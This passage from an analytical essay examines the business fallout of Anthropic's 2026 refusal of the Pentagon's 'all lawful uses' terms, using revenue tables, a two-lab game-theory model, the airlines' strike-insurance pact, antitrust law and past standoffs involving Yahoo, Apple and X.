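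|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About 45% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Run rates, which scale a company's recent revenue up to a full year, show more detail. Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion in April, Asianet Newsable reported. The figures for February and May come from Particle News, and those for July and October are Sacra's own estimates. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* used a figure for July that also works out to about $65 billion.

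| Date | Run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April | More than $30 billion |
| May | $47 billion |
| July | $65 billion |
| October | $80 billion |

Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between February and April, the months on either side of the blacklisting. It rose by less than a quarter between July and October, long after Lin had blocked the boycott. These dates alone are a poor guide to the blacklisting's effect, because they would suggest that it helped.

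Rao had also warned that investors might lose confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but raising money became cheaper. In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, giving the new investors about 7.9% of the company. In May, it raised more than twice as much for about 6.7%. The dispute clearly had not scared investors away, though Anthropic might have given up an even smaller stake without it.

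Anthropic's prospectus was much vaguer than its executives had been in March. The company wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Reuters account printed there gives no estimate of losses so far. The omission isn't strong evidence that the losses were small, because companies write these warnings mainly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits and rarely put a number on a risk unless they must.

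### Exposed revenue then and now

Before the ultimatum, Anthropic was expected to earn $18 billion in 2026. By the third quarter it was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year. The table compares the March estimates with both figures, with "multiple billions" counted as $3 billion.

| Revenue at risk | March estimate | Share of $18 billion | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | $150 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
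| All public sector customers | $500 million | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| The whole business, if the measures had stood | $3 billion | 17% | 4.4% |

The last column assumes that the amounts at risk haven't grown since March, which is probably close enough for direct government sales. Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much government business the company lost, because sales to everyone else grew so much that the share would be below 1% even if Anthropic had kept all the government revenue Ramasamy expected.

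The assumption is much weaker for private customers that also work for the government. If their spending on Claude grew as fast as other customers' spending, they still account for 17% of revenue, which would now be more than $11 billion a year. Anthropic hasn't published their current share, so a full boycott could put between about 4% and 17% of its revenue at risk, or a share outside that range if Rao's "multiple billions" didn't mean three.

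The restrictions that the courts have left in place cover only Pentagon work, which Rao valued at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. Based on the March figures, that is at most about 1.5% of current revenue.

Some exposure is also hard to see from Anthropic's own accounts. The design software company Figma built the AI features in its products for federal agencies on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma warned its shareholders in May that the designation might harm its government sales. A customer like Figma could replace Claude only in its government product, or drop Claude entirely to avoid maintaining two models. Figma issued its warning seven weeks after Lin's injunction, which evidently hadn't ended such worries.

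### Customers who came because of the dispute

Refusing the Pentagon also brought Anthropic customers. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, and downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend. Quartz reported these figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Bloomberg described consumer demand in the following days as "unprecedented".

Downloads are free, so payments are better evidence. Quartz also cited an analysis of card spending by about 28 million US consumers, which found that new paid subscriptions surged and some former users returned. The surge came between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's public statement on 26 February, before OpenAI's deal and before Hegseth had carried out his threat. Some of these people may have been rewarding Anthropic for its position, while others may just have seen the company in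 the news. Anthropic had also launched more than thirty products and features in January, which probably attracted subscribers regardless of the standoff.

None of these sources gives the number of new subscribers. At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed 625,000 lasting subscribers to replace the $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts, which seems achievable for a popular app. It would have needed 12.5 million to replace $3 billion. New subscriptions could plausibly have covered the loss if only the contract had been at stake, but probably not if the boycott had worked.

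### Why fast growth doesn't show that the pressure was harmless

Rao's prediction depended on the measures staying in force, but they did not. Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors was in force for 27 days. The injunction from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) also stopped agencies from instructing contractors to carry out Trump's order. Lin later wrote that the injunction had limited the immediate effects of the government's actions. Because few large companies can replace a software supplier in 27 days, many of those looking for alternatives in March would have had time to change their minds.

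The narrower predictions were more accurate. The Pentagon stopped using Claude, and at least one partner switched. Those losses were too small to show in Anthropic's accounts, as its quarterly revenue grew by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters.

Demand for Claude was also rising before the dispute. Business subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quadrupled between the start of the year and the company's February funding announcement. A government can do real damage to a company growing this fast even if its revenue never falls.

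Suppose the blacklisting cost Anthropic $1 billion in second-quarter revenue. Without it, revenue would have grown by 165% instead of 144%. Both rates are extraordinary, and an outsider would have no way to know that the lower one reflected lost revenue.

Anthropic's forecasts don't help much either. In the spring the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and it took in about $600 million more, according to Bloomberg figures given in *Anthropic showed sharp revenue growth thanks to AI demand*. But it made that forecast after the designation, so the forecast presumably already allowed for some lost business. The older projection of $18 billion for the year is too far off to be useful. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, which is about $32 billion above the projection and a gap more than ten times the loss that anyone would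 be trying to detect.

A shortage of computing power may also have hidden some of the damage. Particle News reported that demand had strained Anthropic's computing supply by early June. A lab that can't serve everyone who wants to buy loses little revenue when one customer leaves, because it can sell the capacity to another. This protection lasts only as long as the shortage, and Anthropic has committed to paying for far more computing power in the years ahead.

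The slower third quarter isn't good evidence of harm either. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz blamed disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The June export controls, which the government later lifted, had also interrupted sales of Anthropic's two newest models. The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation only five days before the quarter ended, too late to affect sales much.

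### What data would settle the question

Anthropic could estimate the damage from its own billing records. Federal contracts are mostly public, so it could separate customers that work for the Pentagon from similar customers that don't, and compare how their spending changed after 27 February.

Suppose the military contractors spent $100 million a month on Claude before the announcement and $180 million a month six months later. If spending by comparable companies with no military work rose from $100 million to $240 million a month over the same period, the blacklisting probably cost Anthropic about $60 million a month, a quarter of what the contractors would otherwise have spent. Total revenue wouldn't show this loss, because the contractors' spending still rose by 80%.

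The comparison would understate the damage if companies with no military work also held back because they feared the government, and overstate it if those companies got computing capacity that contractors had given up. The court dates offer a check. Contractors who were worried about the boycott should have started spending more soon after the injunction on 26 March, while contractors who had found a better model should not have.

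Sales records would help measure losses that revenue figures miss. A pharmaceutical company that shortens its contract by ten months, for example, pays the same amount until the shorter contract ends. Anthropic's sales staff know which customers asked for shorter terms, extra legal protection or a discount because of the dispute, and how often the company lost a bid after a customer raised the designation. The most useful consumer figure would be how many customers who joined in February and March were still paying in the autumn.

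### Why the mix of customers matters more than the contract

The Pentagon contract was a poor measure of what Anthropic had to lose. Under a full boycott, a hypothetical lab with a $200 million Pentagon contract and $6 billion in sales to military contractors could lose $6.2 billion. Another with a $1 billion Pentagon contract and $500 million in sales to contractors could lose only $1.5 billion, despite its larger Pentagon contract. If both labs had the same total revenue, the second lab's refusal would be much easier to believe.

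Many independent customers are also harder to frighten than a few large ones. A government can privately warn ten aerospace companies, but it would need a public order to reach 300,000 businesses, and a company can challenge a public order in court. In March a commentary in Fortune advised Anthropic to grow quickly among American companies with no ties to government contracts. Whether or not Anthropic took the advice, its total revenue has grown so much that losing $3 billion a year would now cost it about 4% of its sales instead of a sixth. Conceding would therefore be the more expensive choice if it drove away just over 4% of the business, which is a much easier case for the company's leaders to make than it was in February. (One company's experience can't prove that a broad customer base is enough, particularly as labs that give in quietly never become part of the comparison.)

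A broad customer base protects a lab only from government pressure applied through its customers. It would not have helped Anthropic if Amazon and Google had stopped renting it computers, and it did not protect the company from the June export controls. The boycott could also return, because the government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

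## Whether labs can refuse together

A lab that refuses alone loses business even if the use it objects to goes ahead. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, giving the Pentagon another supplier. If every leading lab refused the same use, the government would have no good substitute and could hardly blacklist them all. But each lab can profit by accepting while the others refuse.

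### A game with two labs

Suppose a government asks Lab A and Lab B to permit a use that both want to prevent. Preventing it is worth 6 to each lab, but the use goes ahead unless both refuse.

- If both refuse, the government puts some pressure on each, which costs each lab 1 and leaves it with 5.
- If both accept, they share the contract and get 2 each.
- If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract and many of its rival's customers, worth 7 in total, while the lab that refused loses 4.

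| | Lab B refuses | Lab B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 7 |
| **Lab A accepts** | A gets 7, B gets −4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each do better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both therefore accept and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated dealings can rescue the joint refusal. Suppose the government makes a new demand every year, and each lab keeps refusing only as long as the other does. A lab that breaks ranks gets 7 once and then 2 a year, instead of 5 a year. If it values next year's result at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it should keep refusing when

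5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which means that *δ* has to be at least 0.4. A lab with a *δ* of 0.8 passes easily. But if the same lab also sees more than a 50% chance each year that it will run out of money, its effective *δ* falls below 0.4 and it should take the contract. A short runway makes a lab an unreliable ally as well as a weak opponent.

The lab with a *δ* of 0.8 would also accept if the prize were above 17. Its refusal also depends on how soon its rival would find out. If it could accept in secret and collect 7 a year until somebody noticed, it should still refuse if the secret would last four years, but not if it would last five. Classified contracts are therefore a problem, because a lab may not learn for a long time what its competitors have agreed to.

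A penalty for accepting can also help the labs refuse together, even if they deal with the government only once. Suppose staff resignations would reduce either lab's payoff by 3 if it accepted. Each lab would then prefer to do whatever the other does, so it should refuse only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. With a penalty above 6, it should refuse whatever its rival does.

Labs' beliefs about each other therefore matter a great deal, and the Pentagon could influence them. In February, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating, a senior official told Axios that one lab had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. A source identified the lab as xAI. The official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, though people familiar with the two companies' thinking said this was far from clear. Such remarks give a hesitant lab reason to expect that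 it would be refusing alone, whether or not the official intended this.

Joint refusal also gets harder as the number of labs grows, because one acceptance may be enough for the use to go ahead. If six labs each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all six would refuse would be only 53%. Some labs may not want to prevent the use. A coalition without them could still deny the government the best models, which matters if the remaining models are much worse, but a government that needs only an adequate model can ignore the coalition.

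### How strike funds pool endurance

Unions have long dealt with a similar problem by saving dues to pay members during strikes. This lets workers who couldn't otherwise afford a month without wages stay out with the others. Labs could in principle do the same by compensating any lab that a government punishes.

Such funds may not cause more or longer disputes. *On Strike Insurance* (Goerke and Schnabel, 2002), which surveys and models employers' funds, showed that the effect depends on how members pay in and what they receive. Payments make a strike easier to endure, but both sides adjust their demands because they know about the fund.

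In a comparison of 13 countries between 1970 and 1996, countries where national union confederations had strike funds lost about 310 fewer working days per 1,000 employees to disputes than countries without them, after allowing for unemployment and other kinds of strike fund. Countries where national employers' confederations had funds lost about 410 more. One possible reason is that strike pay comes from members' own dues, so every strike reduces the union's funds.

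Goerke and Schnabel warned readers to treat these results very cautiously. They had only 13 observations for five explanatory variables. The three countries with national employers' funds were Finland, Norway and Sweden, which differ from the other countries in many ways besides strike insurance.

### The airlines' Mutual Aid Pact

The Mutual Aid Pact is a closer precedent for labs because its members were competitors. American, Capital, Eastern, Pan American, TWA and United signed it in 1958 to counter the growing power of unions, Time reported. When a strike grounded one member, the others paid it the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, minus the cost of carrying them.

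The airlines later added a guaranteed minimum payment, as the D.C. Circuit (1974) described in a ruling that upheld the agreement. At first the minimum was 25% of the grounded airline's normal operating expenses for the flights it had stopped. From 1969 it was 50% for the first two weeks, falling in stages to 35% after four weeks. If the money from passengers who switched airlines fell short of the minimum, the other members made up the difference, up to 1% of each one's revenue in the previous year.

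Some airlines gained a lot from this arrangement. Strikes had shut Northwest down about one day in ten since 1960, and after one strike it received so much money from its competitors that it made a profit, according to Time.

The unions said the payments encouraged airlines to prolong strikes. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the industry, replied in 1973 that nobody had shown that any airline had done so. The board argued that a grounded airline still had good reason to settle, because even one that made money during a strike usually earned less than normal and then had to win back passengers.

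Later research mostly supports the unions. Unterberger and Koziara examined all the payments and strikes from 1958 to 1978 in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance* (1980). They concluded that the Pact seemed to have brought higher costs and benefits and "longer strikes, but little else." Goerke and Schnabel note that Northrup reached the opposite conclusion in 1977. The question is hard to settle because airlines that expected long strikes had the most reason to want the insurance.

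There is more agreement that the airlines gained little in bargaining. Cremieux (1996), in *Does Strike Insurance Matter*, found no significant effect on the earnings of flight attendants and mechanics. Pilots earned about 3% less, a barely statistically significant difference.

The basic war-of-attrition model predicts this result well. In the earlier example, a lab and a government each lost $100 million a month over a prize worth $1 billion, and their dispute lasted five months on average. If allies covered half of the lab's losses, the government would quit at a rate of 5% a month instead of 10%, and the average dispute would last 6.7 months. The lab would still gain nothing on average by fighting. Pooled money would therefore help a lab survive until a court ruled, but it might not make the government give in sooner.

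The Pact's other function, removing the profit from a rival's trouble, could be more useful to labs. In the two-lab game, a lab that accepts alone gets 7, which is 5 more than if both accept. If it had to give that 5 to the lab that refused, accepting would be worth 2 whatever the other lab did. Each lab should then refuse if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to refuse too.

The guaranteed minimum would have helped Anthropic much less. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, so a 1% limit would have capped its contribution at $131 million, while Anthropic's executives feared losing billions.

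Congress ended the Pact with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Under the U.S. Code's *Mutual aid agreements* section, international carriers can still make such agreements, but an airline grounded by a strike can receive no payments for the first 30 days and at most eight weeks of payments in total. The strikers can also demand binding arbitration. These terms make the agreements of little use to an employer trying to outlast a union.

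### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI said it shared both of Anthropic's red lines and had a third. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But OpenAI also accepted the term Anthropic had refused, allowing the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes.

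Anthropic's contract banned two uses whether or not the law allowed them, while OpenAI's original contract mostly restated existing law. OpenAI's contract barred the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." That clause therefore doesn't apply where none of the three requires human control.

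OpenAI said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes to those rules wouldn't loosen it. The published wording supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" directives, which a government lawyer could read as whatever directives are in force at any given time.

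OpenAI relied more on technical control. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters on them, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, and the agreement doesn't cover that kind of deployment. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, and how much else it knew about the military's use of Claude is disputed. One source told Axios in February that the company had visibility and was confident the Pentagon followed its policies, but another was skeptical. OpenAI thus gave up the principle that a supplier may forbid a lawful use, but kept more practical ability than Anthropic to stop one. The value of that ability depends on whether OpenAI would block a use that the Pentagon considered lawful.

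On 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI announced new language for it. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

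According to daveshap, the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic would have required the company to allow the analysis of purchased data. If so, OpenAI's clause on such data secured within days a limit that Anthropic had been unable to get. The Pentagon may have cared more about having a supplier accept its authority than about this particular use. Or it may have considered the new wording weak enough to tolerate, since it covers only "deliberate" tracking and has to be read together with existing law.

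OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and it said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. But by signing first, OpenAI had already shown that the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic.

### What the other companies accepted

Google signed its own classified deal in late April. According to The Next Web, the deal allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose," and Google confirmed this a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive to refuse. Alex Turner, one of the employees who publicly criticized the deal, said he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

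Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the terms of Google's Pentagon deal as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the model, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). A Google spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, Engadget reported, but that view doesn't bind the Pentagon.

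In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It could refuse that project without challenging the Pentagon's general policy, and because it withdrew privately, its decision gave no support to Anthropic.

By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

| Company | Position on "all lawful uses" | Stated limits | Known means of enforcing them |
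|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, even if lawful | Contract terms only |
| OpenAI | Accepted | No domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, mostly as existing law defines them | Its own filters, cloud-only access, cleared staff, ending the contract |
| Google | Accepted | Opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly no veto |
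| xAI | Accepted at any classification level | None reported | None reported |

The order of events fits the two-lab game. xAI accepted before the ultimatum, OpenAI as soon as Anthropic was out, and Google two months later, when the Pentagon already had other suppliers and could offer looser terms. Fortune noted that Google could now point out that it was not the only company to agree, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. However, the labs might have accepted even if they had expected the others to refuse. Google had sought defense work for years, and OpenAI said it believed the US military needed strong AI models.

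### Who supported Anthropic, and who stayed silent

Companies that would not refuse alongside Anthropic could still reduce what it lost by refusing. Microsoft did this most openly when it asked on 10 March to file a brief supporting a temporary order against the designation. Microsoft (2026) said it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given itself six months to switch but had given its contractors no such period, so Microsoft and others would have to start rebuilding their products at once.

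Microsoft also warned that companies would become more hesitant to build on each other's technology if the government could turn a contract dispute into a security finding. This argument applies to any supplier, whatever it refuses. On the red lines, Microsoft opposed domestic mass surveillance but otherwise said only that machines should not be able to start a war without human control. That limit is much narrower than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because it would still allow them to kill people in a war that humans had started.

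Microsoft's later acceptance of the Pentagon's terms was consistent with its brief, in which it objected to the punishment, asked for time to negotiate, and cited OpenAI's agreement as a sign that a settlement was possible.

Other supporters had similar aims:

- **Rivals' staff:** The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who backed Anthropic in court argued that punishing it would damage American competitiveness in AI. Nolan notes that they signed in a personal capacity, so they committed their employers to nothing.
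- **Trade associations:** Groups representing companies such as Google and Apple urged Trump to reconsider in early March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). TechNet and three other associations then filed a brief about the harm to the industry.
- **Former officials:** Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, and retired military leaders wrote to Congress that the law was meant for foreign adversaries.

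The companies with the most influence over Anthropic's survival said little under their own names. Duffy listed Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Amazon, Google and major investors among those that had said almost nothing publicly by early March, and called their silence "acquiescence." Lockheed said only that it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption. A trade association lets a company object without attracting attention to itself, which may explain why Google's interests were represented in court without its name.

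The supporters gave up little by offering this support, and it did not bring Anthropic an ally in its negotiations. It may still have helped in court, where Anthropic needed to show that the designation harmed the public as well as itself. In the two-lab game, such help reduces the loss from refusing alone but does not make accepting less attractive. Even if it reduced the refusing lab's loss from 4 to 1, accepting would still be the better choice for both labs.

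### What antitrust law allows

Labs that agree to refuse together also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to supply a customer except on certain terms is a classic example. Each lab may still refuse on its own, even if it knows that its rivals are refusing too.

Good intentions are not a reliable defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had stopped defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. The Court accepted that better pay might be good for the clients but held the boycott illegal anyway.

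Labs could answer that they would be refusing on principle, not to raise prices. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its organizers sought equal rights rather than commercial advantage. But those boycotters were customers and citizens, whereas labs are competing sellers. A joint refusal by labs would fall somewhere between these cases, and few companies would want to test the question in court.

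Labs can be sued merely for taking similar positions in public. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit doesn't concern military red lines, and it may fail because courts generally want more than similar public statements as proof of an agreement. But a lab's lawyers will probably advise more caution while the case is open.

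Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver would be of limited use to labs resisting the government that grants it. The executive branch could let labs share information about dangerous models, but an administration that blacklisted one lab for refusing a contract term would hardly authorize several to refuse it together. A regulator did approve the airlines' pact, but the airlines were using it to resist unions rather than the regulator itself.

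The objection that private companies should not veto the decisions of an elected government is also stronger against a joint refusal than against one lab's, because the leading labs together could deny the military a capability that Congress has not prohibited.

Labs have safer ways to help each other. Competitors may generally lobby Congress together or support each other in court, as the trade associations did. Each lab can also publish its own contract terms so the others can see whether it has kept its red lines, as long as it isn't using publication to arrange an agreement. Labs could lobby for a law against the uses they object to. If Congress banned mass surveillance of the kind Amodei described, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and no lab would lose business by insisting on the ban. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

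OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon would convene a working group of leading labs, cloud companies and officials. Labs could raise concerns there, but the Pentagon, which is also their customer, would run the meetings.

### The Paris Call

The broadest public commitment labs have made together is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

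The Call lacks nearly everything that makes joint refusal of a government stable in the two-lab game. Its signers did not agree on a use to refuse, and a company that breaks its promises faces no set penalty beyond embarrassment. Neither Google nor the United States signed. The shared alerts could help labs learn about each other's problems, but a government is unlikely to let them report an incident on a classified network. OpenAI and Microsoft had accepted the Pentagon's terms months earlier and could join the Call without giving up those contracts.

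## Earlier standoffs between companies and governments

Other companies had refused a government alone before Anthropic did. Seven earlier disputes, between 1951 and 2024, help distinguish the five views. The companies range from Apple to an email service run by one man. Yahoo, Apple and X are the most useful cases because each had plenty of money behind it, but Yahoo and X gave in and Apple never did.

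### Yahoo and a fine that doubled every week

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the US government order internet companies to help monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. The government served Yahoo with such orders on 8 November 2007, and Yahoo refused the same day. *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2008), a Justice Department official's sworn statement, includes their letters as attachments.

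Yahoo's lawyer argued that the orders might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. He also had a commercial reason to object, because customers were already suing phone companies for helping with warrantless surveillance, and Yahoo's legal protection against such suits might run out before the orders did. An order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears these cases in secret, would give the company immunity. Yahoo therefore said it would not assist "absent a Court Order compelling such assistance."

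The court issued that order on 25 April 2008. Yahoo appealed, and said on 6 May that it would not comply until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still did not comply. On 9 May, the court refused to suspend it. Yahoo (2008) told the court that it started complying on 12 May, the day its lawyer received the decision.

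Yahoo had a comfortable reserve. Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2008) lists $2.8 billion in cash and marketable debt securities at the end of March, which would have covered a flat fine of $250,000 a day for 31 years. But a fine that doubles every week adds up, after *n* weeks, to

$1.75 million × (2^*n* − 1)

The fine would have come to $26 million after four weeks and another $420 million over the next four, in line with estimates from Yahoo's lawyers in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. By the end of the twelfth week, it would have used up Yahoo's entire 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, according to a Washington Post article in the NZ Herald.

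The table compares Yahoo's cash with ten times that amount and with Apple's cash in January 2016, which iPhone Life's *Apple's Q1 2016 Earnings Report* put at $216 billion. The table excludes any income during the dispute.

| Cash | How long it covers a flat $250,000 a day | When it runs out if the fine doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|
| $2.8 billion (Yahoo in 2008) | 31 years | Day 75 |
| $28 billion | 312 years | Day 98 |
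| $216 billion (Apple in 2016) | More than 2,300 years | Day 119 |

When a fine doubles every week, a company with twice as much cash can hold out only one week longer. Apple had about 76 times as much money as Yahoo but would have lasted only 44 days longer. A government that can get a court to impose such a fine doesn't need to estimate the company's runway.

Yahoo lost its appeal on 22 August 2008, as the office that oversees US intelligence agencies later confirmed (ODNI, 2014). If the fine had started on 13 May, holding out until the ruling would have cost Yahoo about $41 billion.

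It's hard to say how much the threatened fine influenced Yahoo's decision, since the court never imposed it. Yahoo had said from the beginning that it would obey a court order, so it had never really drawn a red line. The order also gave Yahoo the immunity it had wanted, which removed most of the legal risk of complying, while the fine would have made refusing ruinous. On the view that a refusal is believable when giving in would hurt the company more, both changes made a refusal by Yahoo less believable.

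Yahoo also got no credit from customers for resisting, because the case was secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), exposed PRISM, the surveillance program that Yahoo had been forced to join. Yahoo faced heavy criticism but could not legally reveal that it had fought the government in court, The Washington Post reported. A lab that refuses an order about classified work could be in the same position.

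### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them had used, but could not safely guess its passcode because the phone might erase itself after ten wrong attempts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a judge ordered Apple on 16 February 2016 to disable that feature and the limit on guesses, which might require custom software. Apple publicly refused and asked the court to cancel the order.

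Apple's dispute with the FBI hardly touched its finances, which put no limit on how long it could hold out. Apple (2016) had just announced a record quarterly profit of $18.4 billion, or about $200 million a day, and 66% of its sales came from outside the United States. The FBI was not an important customer, and no court had fined Apple over the dispute.

Apple's wealth was a slight disadvantage in court. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their decisions, as long as the orders don't place an unreasonable burden on outsiders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) argued that a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales could easily spare six of its 100,000 employees for two weeks. A small phone maker might have persuaded a judge that the same work was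 an unreasonable burden.

Apple's main concern was what would happen after it complied. It told the court that it would have to write software to break into its own product, and that other requests would follow. The government dismissed this as a "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy," in a filing quoted by Fortune (2016). But that business concern is a good reason to believe Apple's refusal. If customers bought iPhones partly because nobody else could open them, helping the FBI could have cost Apple far more than two weeks of six engineers' time.

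The government dropped the case before the court ruled. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, it told the judge that an outside company had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later, the FBI had unlocked the phone and no longer needed Apple's help.

The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) describes poor communication between two FBI units before the government took Apple to court in 2016. One unit was leading the search for a way to unlock the iPhone, but its chief had never checked whether anyone had consulted the head of the other. That unit head knew of a vendor that had been working on a method for many months and was almost 90% finished. He began asking vendors for help only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government went to court. The vendor demonstrated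 its method to FBI leaders on 20 March. If the two units had talked in December, the government might never have brought the case.

Some officials also wanted more than the contents of one phone. A colleague told the inspectors that the chief of the unit in charge of the search was "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple had to end. EFF, a digital rights group, took this as a sign that the FBI had wanted a legal precedent. But the inspectors found no evidence that the FBI had been able to open the phone when it told Congress and the court that it couldn't.

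Apple's bank balance alone was enough to predict correctly that it would hold out, but the money made very little difference. A company with a hundredth of Apple's cash could have held out until 28 March just as easily if it could pay its lawyers for six weeks. Apple might also have won, since on 29 February a federal judge in New York had rejected the government's attempt to use the same law to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's phone.

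Being easy to replace helps a company that a government is trying to force to do work, but hurts one that wants the government as a customer. The FBI's substitute for Apple's help ended their dispute because Apple didn't want to do the work. The Pentagon's substitutes for Claude hurt Anthropic because it wanted to keep selling.

### X in Brazil

In April 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to suspend dozens of accounts during an investigation into disinformation and attacks on democracy. Elon Musk, who owns X, refused and called him a censor. In mid-August X closed its Brazilian offices and was left with no legal representative in the country, CNN (2024) reported. Brazilian law requires one, and on 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X nationwide.

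Musk began to comply in September. X named a lawyer as its representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5.2 million in fines. The payment arrived late because X sent it to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days. By then X had met all his demands, as ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* confirmed.

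Musk was the richest person in the world, with a fortune of more than $200 billion, and could have paid the fines almost 40,000 times over. X itself was in worse shape, because it still had about $13 billion of debt from his 2022 takeover and had lost many advertisers, but nobody doubted that he could keep it in business for 39 days.

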